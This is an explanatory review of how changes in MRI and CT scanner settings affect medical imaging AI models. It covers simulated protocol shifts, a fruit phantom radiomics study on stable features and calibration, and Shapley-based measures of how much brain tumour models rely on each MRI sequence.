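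The two networks, nnU-Net (which configures itself for each dataset) and SegResNet, were both trained on 99 scans from five public collections, with a mix of scanners and protocols. On the original Ljubljana scans, nnU-Net had an average lesion F1 of 0.61 and SegResNet 0.44. Simulated copies at the original settings gave the same scores to three decimal places. This match was almost guaranteed, because the texture term is the difference between the real image and the formula's output, so adding it back restores the original.

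### The fitted coefficients as a measure of importance

For each network, Posselt and colleagues fitted a quadratic surface to the 49 average scores:

F1 = c₀ + c₁TE + c₂TI + c₃TE² + c₄TI² + c₅(TE × TI)

The surface fitted to the F1 scores had an R² of 0.982 for nnU-Net and 0.991 for SegResNet. F1 therefore changed smoothly between neighbouring settings, so future tests could use far fewer than 49 versions. The surface describes simulated images, so a high R² can't show that real scans would give the same scores.

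The coefficients serve as a measure of how important each scanner setting is, rather than each image feature. A hospital knows its planned TE before it scans anyone, but it may not know how a change in settings will affect a texture feature. Posselt and colleagues conclude from the coefficients that TE has more influence than TI. This is consistent with the sequence, which is designed to show differences in T2, and with the training images, most of which showed lesions more clearly than the simulations with a short TE.

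The size of the difference depends on how one reads the coefficients. For nnU-Net, the linear coefficient is 0.0224 per millisecond of TE and 0.000942 per millisecond of TI, a ratio of 24. But the linear coefficient of a quadratic is its slope at zero, and no scan has a TE and TI of zero. At the original settings, the slopes are about 0.0020 and 0.0004, a ratio of 5. Protocols also vary TI much more widely, over 700 milliseconds compared with 66 for TE. Putting the extreme settings into the fitted formulas gives these scores:

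| | TI 2200 | TI 2900 |
|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net, TE 84 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| nnU-Net, TE 150 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| SegResNet, TE 84 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| SegResNet, TE 150 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

The formula's values are accurate to a few hundredths. At the original settings, it gives nnU-Net 0.64, and the measured score was 0.61. With TI at 2500, going from the shortest to the longest TE raises nnU-Net's F1 by 0.34. With TE at 112, going from the shortest to the longest TI raises it by 0.32. For SegResNet, the gains are 0.26 and 0.21. Over the range that hospitals use, the two settings matter about equally to nnU-Net, and TE matters only modestly more than TI to SegResNet. As with image features, a per-unit weight has to be multiplied by the likely change before it can be used to judge risk.

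TI's large effect here is surprising, because TI only weakly affected the contrast between lesion and white matter in the worked example. Perhaps a short TI causes errors by making fluid visible again. If so, the estimate for TI depends on fluid, which the simulation reproduces less accurately than any other tissue, so that estimate deserves less trust than the one for TE.

A hospital could use the surface to set limits. If it keeps TI at 2800 milliseconds and accepts a drop of 0.05 in nnU-Net's F1, it can shorten TE from 140 to about 124 milliseconds, according to the formula. Posselt and colleagues think such "safe" ranges are possible at least roughly, but they consider the absolute scores uncertain because they had 20 patients and no real lesion scans at the other settings. The near-zero scores in the worst corner also come from a combination of extreme settings that clinics may rarely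 use.

### A lung nodule detector under simulated CT settings

In 2026 Soliman applied the same idea to a lung nodule detector, using a physics-guided framework that changes one CT setting at a time. Soliman tested an open model from MONAI, a software project for medical AI, on 154 scans from the public LIDC-IDRI collection. The framework simulated a lower dose by adding noise to the finished image, simulated thicker slices by averaging neighbouring ones, and imitated a softer kernel with a filter.

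*Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity* reports sensitivity at three slice spacings, counting only nodules that all four radiologists had marked. The detector found 346 of 408 (84.8%) at 1 mm, 336 (82.4%) at 3 mm and 292 (71.6%) at 5 mm. Sensitivity fell slightly between 1 and 3 mm and much more between 3 and 5 mm. Extending a straight line through the first two results would give 80% at 5 mm.

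The detector was trained on LUNA16, a subset of LIDC-IDRI, so its training data may have included some of these patients. Its sensitivity could be lower on new patients.

The failure region becomes clearer when slice spacing is divided by nodule diameter:

| Slice spacing ÷ nodule diameter | Readings | Nodules found |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 633 | 92.4% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 177 | 78.0% |
| 1 or more | 114 | 61.4% |

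For a 4 mm nodule, the ratio is 0.25 at 1 mm slice spacing and 1.25 at 5 mm. For a 12 mm nodule, it is only 0.42 even at 5 mm. A hospital that follows up large, known tumours could therefore accept thick slices that would be a poor choice for screening. However, part of the gradient comes from nodule size itself, because small nodules have higher ratios and are also harder to find at any spacing. The table also leaves out 300 of the 1,224 readings. Subtracting the table's figures from the totals gives a detection rate of only about 60% for the nodules in those readings.

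Averaging only partly explains why sensitivity in the 5 mm scans depended on a nodule's position. It explains the misses at the boundary between two slices, but not why sensitivity was also lower for nodules centred on a slice (65.9%) than for nodules between those two positions. The paper suggests several reconstruction effects as possible causes, and notes that its method of matching nodules to detections may have introduced slight errors.

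Dose and kernel affected different outputs. Simulated noise lowered the detector's confidence, mostly for nodules under 6 mm, but did not change the measured diameters. The simulated kernel, like the real ones, changed the diameters but not the confidence. Soliman argues that a single image quality score would hide this difference, and that a test should report detection and measurement separately. Noise rarely caused the detector to miss a nodule in these tests, so the drop in confidence is an early warning rather than a measure of how many nodules are missed.

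### Physical simulation and generic corruption

In many robustness tests, the tester rotates or blurs the images, adds noise or changes the contrast, then counts the model's errors. These tests don't require simulating scanner physics. Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests* describes such a test of the model that won a 2017 competition for estimating children's bone age from hand X-rays. The model did well on two sets of unaltered images, but it made clinically significant errors in 57% of its readings of one set after alterations that included rotation, inversion, and changes in brightness and resolution.

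This is a serious weakness, since hospitals store some X-rays rotated or inverted. But a hospital can't use the figure to predict the effect of changing the tube voltage, because no setting on the machine corresponds to "contrast plus 20%". A contrast adjustment changes each pixel according to its brightness, whereas a new TE affects each tissue differently. Two tissues that look equally bright in the old scan can differ in the new one, and no brightness curve applied to the old scan can reproduce that difference.

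Generic tests are more useful for comparing models. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found a very strong correlation between models' performance on artificially corrupted images and on real ones with adverse conditions. However, the images were outdoor scenes and the real disturbances were weather and lighting, so it is doubtful that the correlation extends to scanner changes such as a different reconstruction kernel. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) applies graded artefacts one at a time to the same clean MRI scans, which shows which artefact disturbs a model's internal representation. Its ghosting artefact repeats structures across the image, as a moving patient does, but the paper makes clear that it doesn't model the movement itself.

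The boundary between the two approaches is not sharp, and CT noise shows why. The random noise in a CT scan is roughly proportional to 1/√dose. If the original scan has noise σ, simulating a fraction a of its dose means adding independent noise of

σ × √(1/a − 1)

Simulating half the dose requires adding noise of σ, and simulating a tenth of the dose requires adding 3σ. Adding this noise independently to each voxel gives the right amount of noise but the wrong spatial pattern, because in a real scan, reconstruction spreads each random fluctuation over neighbouring voxels, and some parts of the body are noisier than others.

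Better simulators give the noise a realistic texture. *Analysis of deep learning-based segmentation of lymph nodes* projected the CT image back into the form of raw measurements, added noise there, filtered the noise to match the image and reconstructed it. The study used this method to test a segmentation model at five doses, from 75% down to 5%. *Evaluating the impact of deep learning‐based image denoising on low‐dose CT* added noise to the scanner's own raw data and accounted for the beam-shaping filter, the automatic exposure control and the electronics. Most public collections lack the raw data this second method requires.

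How realistic the simulation must be also depends on the resolution of the images the network receives. *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence* simulated low-dose chest X-rays and found that the noise was less prominent after the images were shrunk to the networks' input size. Averaging an 8 × 8 block of pixels into one reduces independent noise eightfold. An error in the simulated noise may therefore have little effect on a test of such a network but seriously distort a test of a detector that works at full resolution.

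### Agreement with real scans

The main objection to all these simulations is that they leave out manufacturers' image processing and anything the scan header doesn't record. Soliman tested this for the CT kernel by comparing the simulation with real pairs of reconstructions. The simulated kernel changed the measured diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times the 0.27 mm change from the real one. But the real kernel changed the measure of fine image texture about eight times as much as the simulated one did. No single correction factor would fix the simulation, because it overstated one effect and understated the other. Soliman concludes that the simulation shows the pattern of effects in real scans but not their size.

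The Tianjin kernel results mentioned earlier, from a study of another product, support the pattern and show how easily a test can miss a drop in performance. They come from *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* (Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues, 2025). The AI had to decide whether each participant had a solid or partly solid nodule large enough to guide follow-up. Its sensitivity was 77.5% with a medium-soft kernel and 31.5% with a sharp kernel.

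With the sharp kernel, the AI often sorted nodules into the wrong type, a failure that a simulation measuring only detection would have missed. The AI found 87.4% of the important nodules on the medium-soft images and 82.0% on the sharp ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Among nodules that could be matched, its classification agreed with the radiologists' for 50 of 57 with the medium-soft kernel and 11 of 62 with the sharp one. For example, it labelled one solid nodule as calcified, which removed the nodule from consideration.

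Feature importance might have helped here. The sorting step uses five measurements of intensity and texture, the properties that a sharp kernel alters. Anyone who knew this could have chosen that step for testing, but could not have predicted a fall to 31.5%.

Slice thickness had little effect in Tianjin (77.5% at 1 mm and 74.8% at 2 mm), consistent with the small simulated loss at 3 mm. But Mao and colleagues used software to generate the 2 mm images from the 1 mm ones, so this comparison is also partly simulated. Losses on real thick slices can be much greater. Health Imaging's *AI primed for pulmonary nodule detection in adults, falls short* describes software that found 39% of nodules in children at 1 mm and 26% at 3 mm. In *Spatial resolution enhancement using deep learning improves chest disease diagnosis*, four radiologists found 44% to 46% of solid nodules on real 1 mm images but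 21% to 26% on real 5 mm ones. The nodules and readers differ from Soliman's, so these figures don't refute the simulated loss of 13 points at 5 mm, but they suggest the real loss could be larger.

The best real evidence on dose comes from 73 children and young people who had a standard CT and a low-dose one during the same visit. AuntMinnie's *Caution needed when using LDCT with CAD systems for kids* reports that the low-dose scans used 0.32 millisieverts instead of 1.77, and that detection fell more overall for nodules under 5 mm. According to Applied Radiology's *CAD May Decrease Sensitivity of Pediatric Low-Dose Lung CT Scans*, a system called FlyerScan found 190 of 247 nodules at the standard dose and 165 at the low one, while a MONAI detector went from 167 to 154. Both were set to produce two false alarms per scan, so a shifted threshold can't explain the losses. Soliman's simulations,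 which used a MONAI detector too, also showed that noise most reduced detection of small nodules. But FlyerScan lost nearly twice as many nodules as MONAI on the same scans, so a hospital has to run the simulation on the product it uses.

Simulating a whole examination can give results close to real ones when the task is well understood. In *VIRTUAL CLINICAL TRIALS IN MEDICAL IMAGING SYSTEM EVALUATION AND OPTIMISATION*, researchers simulated breasts, lesions, two kinds of mammography and the readers. The simulated AUCs were within 4% of those in a published study with human readers, and the computation took less than four days on one graphics card. However, the comparison was with human performance, and an AI may respond to details of a simulated image that people ignore.

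Tushar and Rubin (2026), in *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs*, ranked five models that answer questions about images, first on artificial lung CT slices and then on real ones. A generative network produced the artificial slices, not a physical simulation of a scanner. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 for whether a nodule was present and for its size, but 0.80 for which lobe it was in. In the lobe task, the model that ranked first on artificial slices was never the best on real ones. Accuracy on that task depended more on the surrounding lung than on the nodule, which suggests that artificial images are a safer guide when the answer depends on the part of the image that the network controls. Even a correct ranking doesn't show how much accuracy any model would lose on a new scanner.

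Missing header values are a problem mostly for MRI. Posselt and colleagues could use only one of their public datasets as the starting point, because the others lacked TE, TI or TR. Their full formula also needs the time of the last echo in each cycle, which the header omits. They assumed this was twice the TE, but in the volunteers' scans it was 30% higher than that. Correcting the value made no difference, because TR was so long that the term containing it was close to zero. Omitting specially shaped radio pulses and methods of speeding up the scan, which are common in 3D sequences, could matter more. *Physics-informed self-supervised generation of digital brain MRI phantoms from weighted images* (2026) replaces the short formula with a simulator that can model other pulse sequences. The method turns ordinary scans into maps of tissue properties and uses these to generate images under three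 protocols it wasn't trained on. The images were anatomically plausible, which is an easier standard to meet than matching a real scan of the same person.

Proprietary processing is harder to simulate. Nobody outside Hologic could have reproduced the Aberdeen update from published information, and a formula for X-ray physics would have predicted no change, because the update was to software.

For CT, a hospital that has kept its raw data can reconstruct old scans with the manufacturer's own software, which includes the hidden steps. *How scan parameter choice affects deep learning-based coronary artery disease assessment* cites a test in which researchers reconstructed 24 patients' scans in 16 ways. The kernel, noise reduction strength and reconstruction type all affected the sensitivity of a commercial nodule detector. The hospital needs simulation only for changes in the exposure itself,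 such as a lower dose. An MRI scan recorded at one echo time can't be reconstructed at another. A hospital planning such a change could scan a few volunteers with both protocols, as Posselt and colleagues did, and measure the simulation's error before relying on it.

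## A fruit phantom: models built on features that stay stable when the protocol changes

Scanning a phantom keeps the anatomy fixed, as a simulation does, but the images also include everything the scanner does, even the steps that no formula covers. *Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios* (Khan, Bernatz and colleagues, 2025) used a phantom of 16 fruits (four kiwis, four limes, four apples and four onions). Every fruit was scanned with five MRI sequences, and models classified each fruit by type. Because the same fruits appear in every sequence and their types are known, a wrong answer on a new sequence can't come from different patients or a doubtful diagnosis.

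The team wanted to know whether a model performs better on a new sequence if its developers first discard every measurement that varies between repeat scans. If so, developers could partly protect a model against a protocol change before the change happens.

### From pixels to radiomics features

The models received radiomics features instead of images. A person outlined each fruit with semi-automatic software, and the program PyRadiomics turned the outlined region into 107 numbers. Some describe shape, such as the greatest diameter. Others describe brightness, and most describe texture, meaning how brightness varies between neighbouring voxels.

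One texture feature, contrast, is the average squared difference in grey level between neighbours. Suppose four pixels in a row have brightness values of 10, 40, 60 and 110. The software groups brightness into steps of 25, which gives grey levels of 1, 2, 3 and 5. The differences are 1, 1 and 2, so the contrast is (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2. If another sequence doubles every brightness value, the grey levels become 1, 4, 5 and 9, and the contrast rises to (9 + 1 + 16) / 3 = 8.7. The row is still four pixels long, so a feature that measures its length stays the same. (The real calculation covers neighbours in all directions.)

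### How repeat scans identify stable features

The stability test came from Bernatz, Zhdanovich and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of rescanning and repositioning on radiomic features employing a multi-object phantom*. They scanned the fruits on one 3-tesla Siemens machine, repositioned them and scanned them again. One reader outlined the fruits twice, a month apart, and a second reader did so independently. For each feature and sequence, the team calculated the concordance correlation coefficient,

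CCC = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

where x and y are the values from the first and second scan, s_x² and s_y² are their variances, and s_xy is their covariance. A CCC of 1 means that every fruit had the same value twice. If four fruits measure 1, 2, 3 and 4 the first time and 2, 3, 4 and 5 the second, the ordinary correlation is perfect, but the CCC is only 0.71 because every value has moved.

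A feature counted as stable if its CCC was at least 0.90, the differences between repeats were small compared with the range among the fruits, and the readers' outlines gave similar values. The number of stable features depended heavily on the sequence, with 84 for a T2 map (which measures T2 directly in milliseconds), 59 for FLAIR, and between 20 and 29 for each of the other three. Only eight features were stable in all five sequences. Seven describe the size or proportions of the outline, such as its greatest diameter, and the eighth describes texture.

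Khan and colleagues trained models on these eight features, on the features that were stable within one sequence, and on all 107. The single-sequence sets contain 27 to 84 features. The team credits these sets to the 2021 study, although that study's counts are slightly lower for three of the sequences.

Bernatz and colleagues compared each sequence only with itself, so they did not show that the eight features are "protocol-invariant", as the preprint calls them. Average brightness on a T2 map is highly repeatable, but a T1-weighted image of the same fruit gives a completely different number. A feature could therefore pass the test in all five sequences and still have very different values from one sequence to the next. The seven shape features are fairly safe from this because they depend only on the outline, but the texture feature lacks that protection.

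### Results on an unfamiliar sequence

The models were XGBoost classifiers, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and Khan and colleagues scored them by F1. In the hardest test, they trained the models on T2 maps and tested them on HASTE, a fast T2-weighted sequence. The eight-feature model kept an F1 above 0.86. The model with all 107 features fell to 0.29, barely above the score of about 0.25 expected from guessing among four equally common fruits. Models that used the features stable in one sequence scored between these two, keeping about 65% of their original performance.

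The preprint gives three different figures for the all-feature models: a 40% drop in the abstract, about 30% of baseline kept under the hardest shift (a 70% drop) in the results section, and 52% kept in the discussion. An F1 of 0.29 fits only the second figure. The 40% may be an average over milder tests, but that isn't stated in the preprint. The same pair of scores, 0.86 and 0.29, also appears for a different test in which the phantom was rotated as well.

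The preprint's scores have a more serious problem. In its test within single sequences, for example, the training and test data came from different scans and outlines of the same 16 fruits. Bernatz and colleagues had found that one diameter, measured on HASTE images, could tell all 120 pairs of fruits apart. A model given precise diameters could therefore recognise an individual fruit it had already seen, without learning what limes have in common. This would favour the eight features, most of which measure size.

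The journal version, *Robustness of radiomics-based machine learning to real-world MRI distribution shifts* (2026), removes this problem by keeping the test fruits out of training. The eight features still retained substantially more predictive power when the sequence changed. On a familiar sequence, however, all three feature sets performed comparably, whereas the preprint had reported an F1 of 0.98 for the eight features and 0.95 for those stable in one sequence. The direction of the main result is therefore more reliable than the preprint's exact scores.

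The effect would also be smaller in most hospitals. A model trained on T2 values in milliseconds can't be expected to work on HASTE images, which have arbitrary brightness units, and no hospital would knowingly use it that way. A software update or a different echo time is a much smaller change.

Even with the eight features, models trained on HASTE alone scored only 0.30 to 0.41 when the sequence and the outlines both changed. The preprint attributes this to HASTE having the fewest stable features, but these models used the same eight features as the others. HASTE had the thickest slices of the five sequences (6 mm), which might have distorted the measured lengths.

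Training on several sequences helped. The table gives the preprint's average loss of performance for models with the eight features.

| Sequences in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss on unfamiliar data | 31% | 22% | 15% | 11% | 8% |

The last figure reflects the effects of rotating the phantom and outlining only the middle half of each fruit. It doesn't measure the effect of a protocol change, because the model was trained on all five sequences.

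When trained on all five sequences, the all-feature models did almost as well as the eight-feature models on the rotated phantom, with average F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.81. This conflicts with the preprint's statement that training on several sequences made the all-feature models worse. The result suggests that a developer who can collect scans from every protocol in use has less need to discard features. On the half outlines, the eight-feature models still did better (0.68 against 0.53), but they also lost accuracy, because cutting a fruit in half changes its measured size. Shape features stay stable across sequences only if the outline stays the same. An apple's outline is easier to keep the same than that of a tumour whose edge is sharp in one sequence and blurred in another.

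### Why confidence failed more than accuracy

Khan and colleagues also measured probability calibration, using the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, an analyst sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

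An invented example with 100 predictions shows what happens if a new sequence makes a model less accurate but no less confident.

| | Average confidence | Right on the familiar sequence | Right on the new sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 confident predictions | 0.95 | 57 (95%) | 33 (55%) |
| 40 less confident predictions | 0.70 | 28 (70%) | 14 (35%) |

The ECE is 0 on the familiar sequence and 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.38 on the new one. A hospital that sent only the less confident cases to a doctor would let 27 errors through on the new sequence, compared with 3 on the familiar one.

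The preprint concluded that XGBoost was inherently well calibrated, with a stable ECE of about 0.12. The journal version instead reports that calibration was far more vulnerable than accuracy, and that the ECE reached 0.4 when the sequence and outlines changed together. The stricter separation of training and test fruits probably explains the reversal, because when a model can recognise individual fruits from training, its confident predictions are more likely to be correct. Even in the preprint, the all-feature models were poorly calibrated under severe shifts, with an ECE of 0.25 to 0.30.

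With only 16 fruits, chance alone would produce some calibration error. A perfectly calibrated model making 16 independent predictions at 90% confidence would have an ECE of about 0.06 on average. An ECE of 0.4 is far too large to be due to chance.

Calibration can fail more easily than accuracy because a model can give the correct fruit the highest score even when that score is too high or too low. Decision trees add to the problem because their confidence doesn't necessarily drop when a value lies far outside the training data. Suppose that all kiwis in training had a brightness below 200 and all apples were between 200 and 300. A tree that splits at 200 would treat a kiwi with a brightness of 900 in a new sequence exactly like a typical apple.

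Temperature scaling, a common remedy, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose the constant using validation data, so it can't correct for a sequence missing from that data. In the preprint, it lowered the ECE by only 0.01. Augmenting the training data with varied outlines and rotated images worked better. On half outlines, it lowered the ECE from 0.142 to 0.092 according to the preprint's text, but from 0.25 to 0.12 according to its summary table. In the journal version, augmentation was applied to the features instead. It also improved calibration more consistently than temperature scaling, but its effect on accuracy was mixed.

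### When importance rests on unstable features

Khan and colleagues did not calculate feature importance, but their results imply that the 107-feature model relied heavily on features other than the eight stable ones. Those eight were among the 107, so if the model had relied mainly on them, it should have done about as well as the eight-feature model instead of scoring 0.29.

The fruit results suggest that, before anyone scans a patient with a new protocol, a developer could calculate each feature's importance and see how much of the total belongs to features that failed a stability test. If most of it does, the model is at risk. This check is an inference, and the preprint did not test whether this share predicts how much accuracy a model will lose.

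In a linear model, multiplying a feature's shuffling importance by 1 − CCC estimates the squared error that a protocol change causes through that feature, provided the CCC compares the old protocol with the new one rather than two scans with the same protocol. Shuffling the feature changes the output by a mean square of twice the feature's variance times its squared weight. For a small shift, 1 − CCC is roughly the feature's mean squared shift divided by twice its variance. The variance cancels in the product, leaving the squared weight times the mean squared shift, which is the square of the weight-times-displacement rule for a single feature. Suppose that shuffling a diameter changes the output by a mean square of 20 and shuffling a texture feature changes it by 8. If their CCCs between protocols are 0.99 and 0.80, the expected squared errors are 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 and 8 × 0.20 = 1.6, so the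 texture feature's expected squared error is eight times as large even though the feature is less important.

Published lists of stable features don't transfer well, which limits their use to a developer who has no scans from the new protocol. An earlier fruit phantom study at another hospital found 15 features that were stable in every sequence, and none of the eight found by Bernatz and colleagues was among them. The review *Enhancing the Clinical Utility of Radiomics* lists a brain MRI study in which only 8 of 1,596 features were repeatable in all centres.

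Moving from a phantom to living tissue may be less of an obstacle. In *¹⁹F MRI radiomic features*, 401 of the 466 features that were stable in two liquid phantoms remained stable in mice with tumours. The study was a small pilot and used an unusual kind of MRI that detects an injected fluorine compound.

### Stable features in patients

Fruits are easy to tell apart. One apple and one lime differed clearly in 478 of the 530 combinations of feature and sequence that Bernatz and colleagues examined. In tumours, however, a stable feature such as diameter may say little about biology, and the informative texture features may be unstable. Models built on stable features could then keep their performance under a new protocol only because it was low to begin with.

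The most encouraging result in patients comes from throat cancer. In *Post-processing steps improve generalisability and robustness of an MRI-based radiogenomic model*, Ahmadian, Bodalal and colleagues (2025) used MRI to predict whether human papillomavirus had caused the tumour. They trained their model on 91 patients from one Dutch centre and tested it on 157 from another, which used different scanners and a different version of the sequence. With all 1,184 features, the AUC was 0.79 at the first centre and 0.52 at the second. Removing features that differed between the first centre's two scan protocols, or between the people outlining the tumours, raised the AUC at the second centre to 0.64. Also removing near-duplicate features raised it to 0.72, so only part of the gain came from stability.

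The decision threshold was still wrong. The improved model correctly classified 96% of virus-related tumours at the second centre but only 25% of the others. The team then used ComBat, a statistical method that adjusts each feature's mean and spread to match another centre's. The AUC stayed almost unchanged at 0.73, but sensitivity and specificity were better balanced, at 73% and 59%. As in mammography, ranking and threshold needed separate fixes. ComBat needs scans from the new centre, so it can't prepare a model for a protocol that nobody has used yet.

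*Exploring the Impact of T2-Weighted MRI Fat Saturation on Radiomics Stability* (Thulasi Seetha, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) measured stability between two protocols directly, using 52 pairs of T2-weighted brain scans. Each pair came from one patient during a single visit, with one scan using fat saturation, a setting that suppresses the signal from fat, and the other not. Even after ComBat, only 204 of 1,911 features (10.7%) had a CCC of at least 0.85.

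The researchers then predicted brain damage after proton therapy in 80 patients with a mixture of the two scan types. Restricting the model to the stable features raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.57, which is still poor. The largest gain, from 0.51 to 0.70, came from a separate analysis of 35 patients who had both types of scan, using only their scans without fat saturation. That analysis involved no change of protocol, so robustness to protocol changes can't explain the gain. There were about 50 times as many features as patients, so discarding any large group of noisy features might have helped. Only 12 of the 35 patients had the damage, so even this gain is uncertain.

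A larger study shows how stable features can appear to help when they don't. In *Improving radiomic model reliability using robust features from perturbations for head-and-neck carcinoma*, Teng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used CT scans from 1,419 patients to predict whether cancer would recur or spread. They shifted and rotated each image, added noise, varied the tumour outlines, and kept the features that changed least.

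| | All features | Stable features | Most stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC in training | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| AUC in testing | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Average gap | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The gap between training and test scores nearly halved because the training score fell, while accuracy on new patients hardly changed. Teng and colleagues nevertheless describe the smaller gap as better generalisability. In one dataset, the strictest filter lowered the test AUC for recurrence by 0.10, presumably because it removed useful information. Stable features did make predictions more consistent when the same scan was altered slightly, which is valuable, but consistent predictions can still be wrong.

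Demircioğlu (2025), in *Rethinking feature reproducibility in radiomics*, argues that stability and predictive value are independent. For example, a model might estimate a tumour's volume by adding up its area in three slices. If the patient lies at a slightly different angle in the next scan, the areas might change from 2, 5 and 3 to 4, 4 and 2, but the total is still 10. A filter that judges features one at a time would discard all three areas because each is unstable. The argument works when the changes cancel, as they do for small movements, but a new protocol that enlarged all three areas would change the total.

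Demircioğlu tested the idea on four sets of tumour scans, using neighbouring slices as a substitute for repeat scans. Stable features clearly gave the best models in only one set, which covered liver metastases. In another, which covered soft-tissue tumours, unstable features predicted better than stable ones. The test data came from the same sources as the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would perform under a new protocol.

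Few studies have selected features on a phantom and then used them in patients. In *Robust vs. Non-robust radiomic features*, Hosseini, Hajianfar and colleagues (2025) moved a lung phantom to imitate breathing during PET, a scan that maps a radioactive tracer. They kept the features that changed little and used them to predict whether lung cancer had entered nearby vessels in 126 patients. The best model had an AUC of 92% with the stable features and 95% with all features, but its accuracy was 86% with the stable features and 67% with all features. Sensitivity was 100% in both cases, so the stable features produced fewer false alarms at the threshold used, although they ranked patients slightly less well. These are the best results from 15 combinations of methods, so part of the difference may be luck.

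Demircioğlu also cites a study of plasma cell disorders that tested models at outside hospitals. The model with only stable features lost the least performance there, but the model with all features still performed better. A developer choosing between two such models should therefore compare their accuracy on the new scans as well as how much performance each one loses.

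## Brain MRI: measuring which sequences a model relies on

A radiomics model can have hundreds of inputs, and a hospital planning a new protocol can't easily tell which of them will change. It does know in advance which MRI sequences it will shorten or drop, so it could use a measure of how much an AI model relies on each sequence. Most research on such measures concerns models that outline or grade gliomas, a common type of brain tumour.

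### How four sequences reach the model

These models usually take four sequences of the same brain.

| Sequence | What it shows |
|---|---|
| T1 | anatomy |
| Contrast-enhanced T1 (T1c) | tumour that lights up after an injection of contrast agent, where the barrier between blood and brain is damaged |
| T2 | fluid, including swelling, as bright |
| FLAIR | swelling and infiltrating tumour as bright, with free fluid dark |

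A segmentation model outlines three nested regions. The enhancing tumour is the part that is bright on T1c. The tumour core adds dead and non-enhancing tissue, and the whole tumour adds the surrounding swelling (oedema). Researchers score each outline with the Dice overlap, which is 1 for a perfect match:

Dice = 2 × voxels in both outlines / (voxels in the model's outline + voxels in the correct one)

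If a model marks 100 voxels, the tumour has 120 and the two outlines share 88, the Dice is 176 / 220 = 0.80.

Most networks receive the four scans as channels of one image, much as a photograph has red, green and blue channels. The first layer mixes the sequences by multiplying each channel by its own weights and adding the results. Such a network doesn't check that the fourth channel contains a FLAIR scan.

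When a sequence is missing, software commonly fills its channel with zeros, but a hospital can also substitute another sequence. *Fully automated MR-based virtual biopsy of primary CNS lymphomas* used HD-GLIO, a tumour model trained on all four sequences, for patients who had no T2 scans. The researchers put the FLAIR scan in both the FLAIR and T2 channels, then checked the model's outlines against 213 manual outlines of gliomas and 24 of lymphomas. The check was important because free fluid is bright on T2 and dark on FLAIR. An altered sequence, such as a FLAIR scan with a new echo time, enters its usual channel with no sign that anything has changed.

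### Removal importance and Shapley importance

Let D(S) be a model's average Dice when it receives only the sequences in the set S. The removal importance of a sequence is the loss when it alone is missing:

D(all) − D(all except i)

The Shapley importance is the Shapley value calculated from D. For n sequences, the two-input formula becomes

sum over sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [D(S and i) − D(S)]

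Four sequences have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, from none to all, and the analyst tests the model on each. This gives eight comparisons per sequence, each measuring the gain from adding it to a different subset of the other three. In the average, adding the sequence first has a weight of 1/4, adding it last has 1/4, and the six comparisons in between have 1/12 each. The gain from adding a sequence last is its removal importance, so removal importance makes up only a quarter of the average.

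The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a model takes two sequences that show nearly the same thing. Either alone gives a Dice of 0.80, both give 0.82 and neither gives 0. The Shapley value of each is

½ × (0.82 − 0.80) + ½ × (0.80 − 0) = 0.41

yet removing one costs only 0.02. Now suppose that the sequences are useful mainly in combination, so that either alone gives only 0.10.

| | Nearly interchangeable | Useful in combination |
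|---|---|---|
| Dice with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Dice with either one | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Dice with both | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Cost of removing one | 0.02 | 0.72 |

The Shapley values are identical because they divide the full score of 0.82 among the sequences, and two sequences with equal roles get equal shares. Removal importance, unlike Shapley values, predicts how much the score will fall when one sequence is lost, but only if the others stay the same. In the first model, the drops from removing each sequence alone add up to 0.04, although losing both would lower the score by 0.82. A new scanner changes every sequence at once, so a hospital replacing its scanner can't rely on tests that remove one sequence at a time.

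Both measures describe one trained model. Only retraining shows whether another model could manage without the sequence.

### Heatmaps and measured importance

Testing 16 subsets requires cases with known answers. A heatmap needs only the model and one scan, so it would be a convenient substitute if it highlighted the right sequences. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) tested 16 heatmap methods on a network that classified gliomas as low-grade or high-grade with about 88% accuracy. They calculated each sequence's Shapley value from the network's test accuracy, replacing the missing sequences with zeros. They then added up the positive heatmap values in each sequence and compared the ranking by these totals with the ranking by Shapley value.

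Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of sequences and 0 if they agree on half. Three methods gave the same map for all four sequences, so they could not rank them. The other 13 had average scores between 0.27 and 0.87, with the plain gradient at 0.47. Four sequences form six pairs, so on average the best method put about 5.6 pairs in the right order and the worst about 3.8, while guessing would get 3 right. Jin and colleagues conclude that most methods identified the important sequences but varied widely from case to case, which seems too favorable to the lowest-scoring methods.

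They also built a test with a known right answer. In artificial tumour images, the tumour's shape on T1c always matched the grade, while its shape on FLAIR matched 70% of the time. When the two shapes indicated different grades in testing, the network's prediction almost always matched T1c, so a faithful T1c heatmap would have been concentrated on the tumour. The best method placed 49% of its T1c heat there, and 14 of the 16 methods placed 23% or less.

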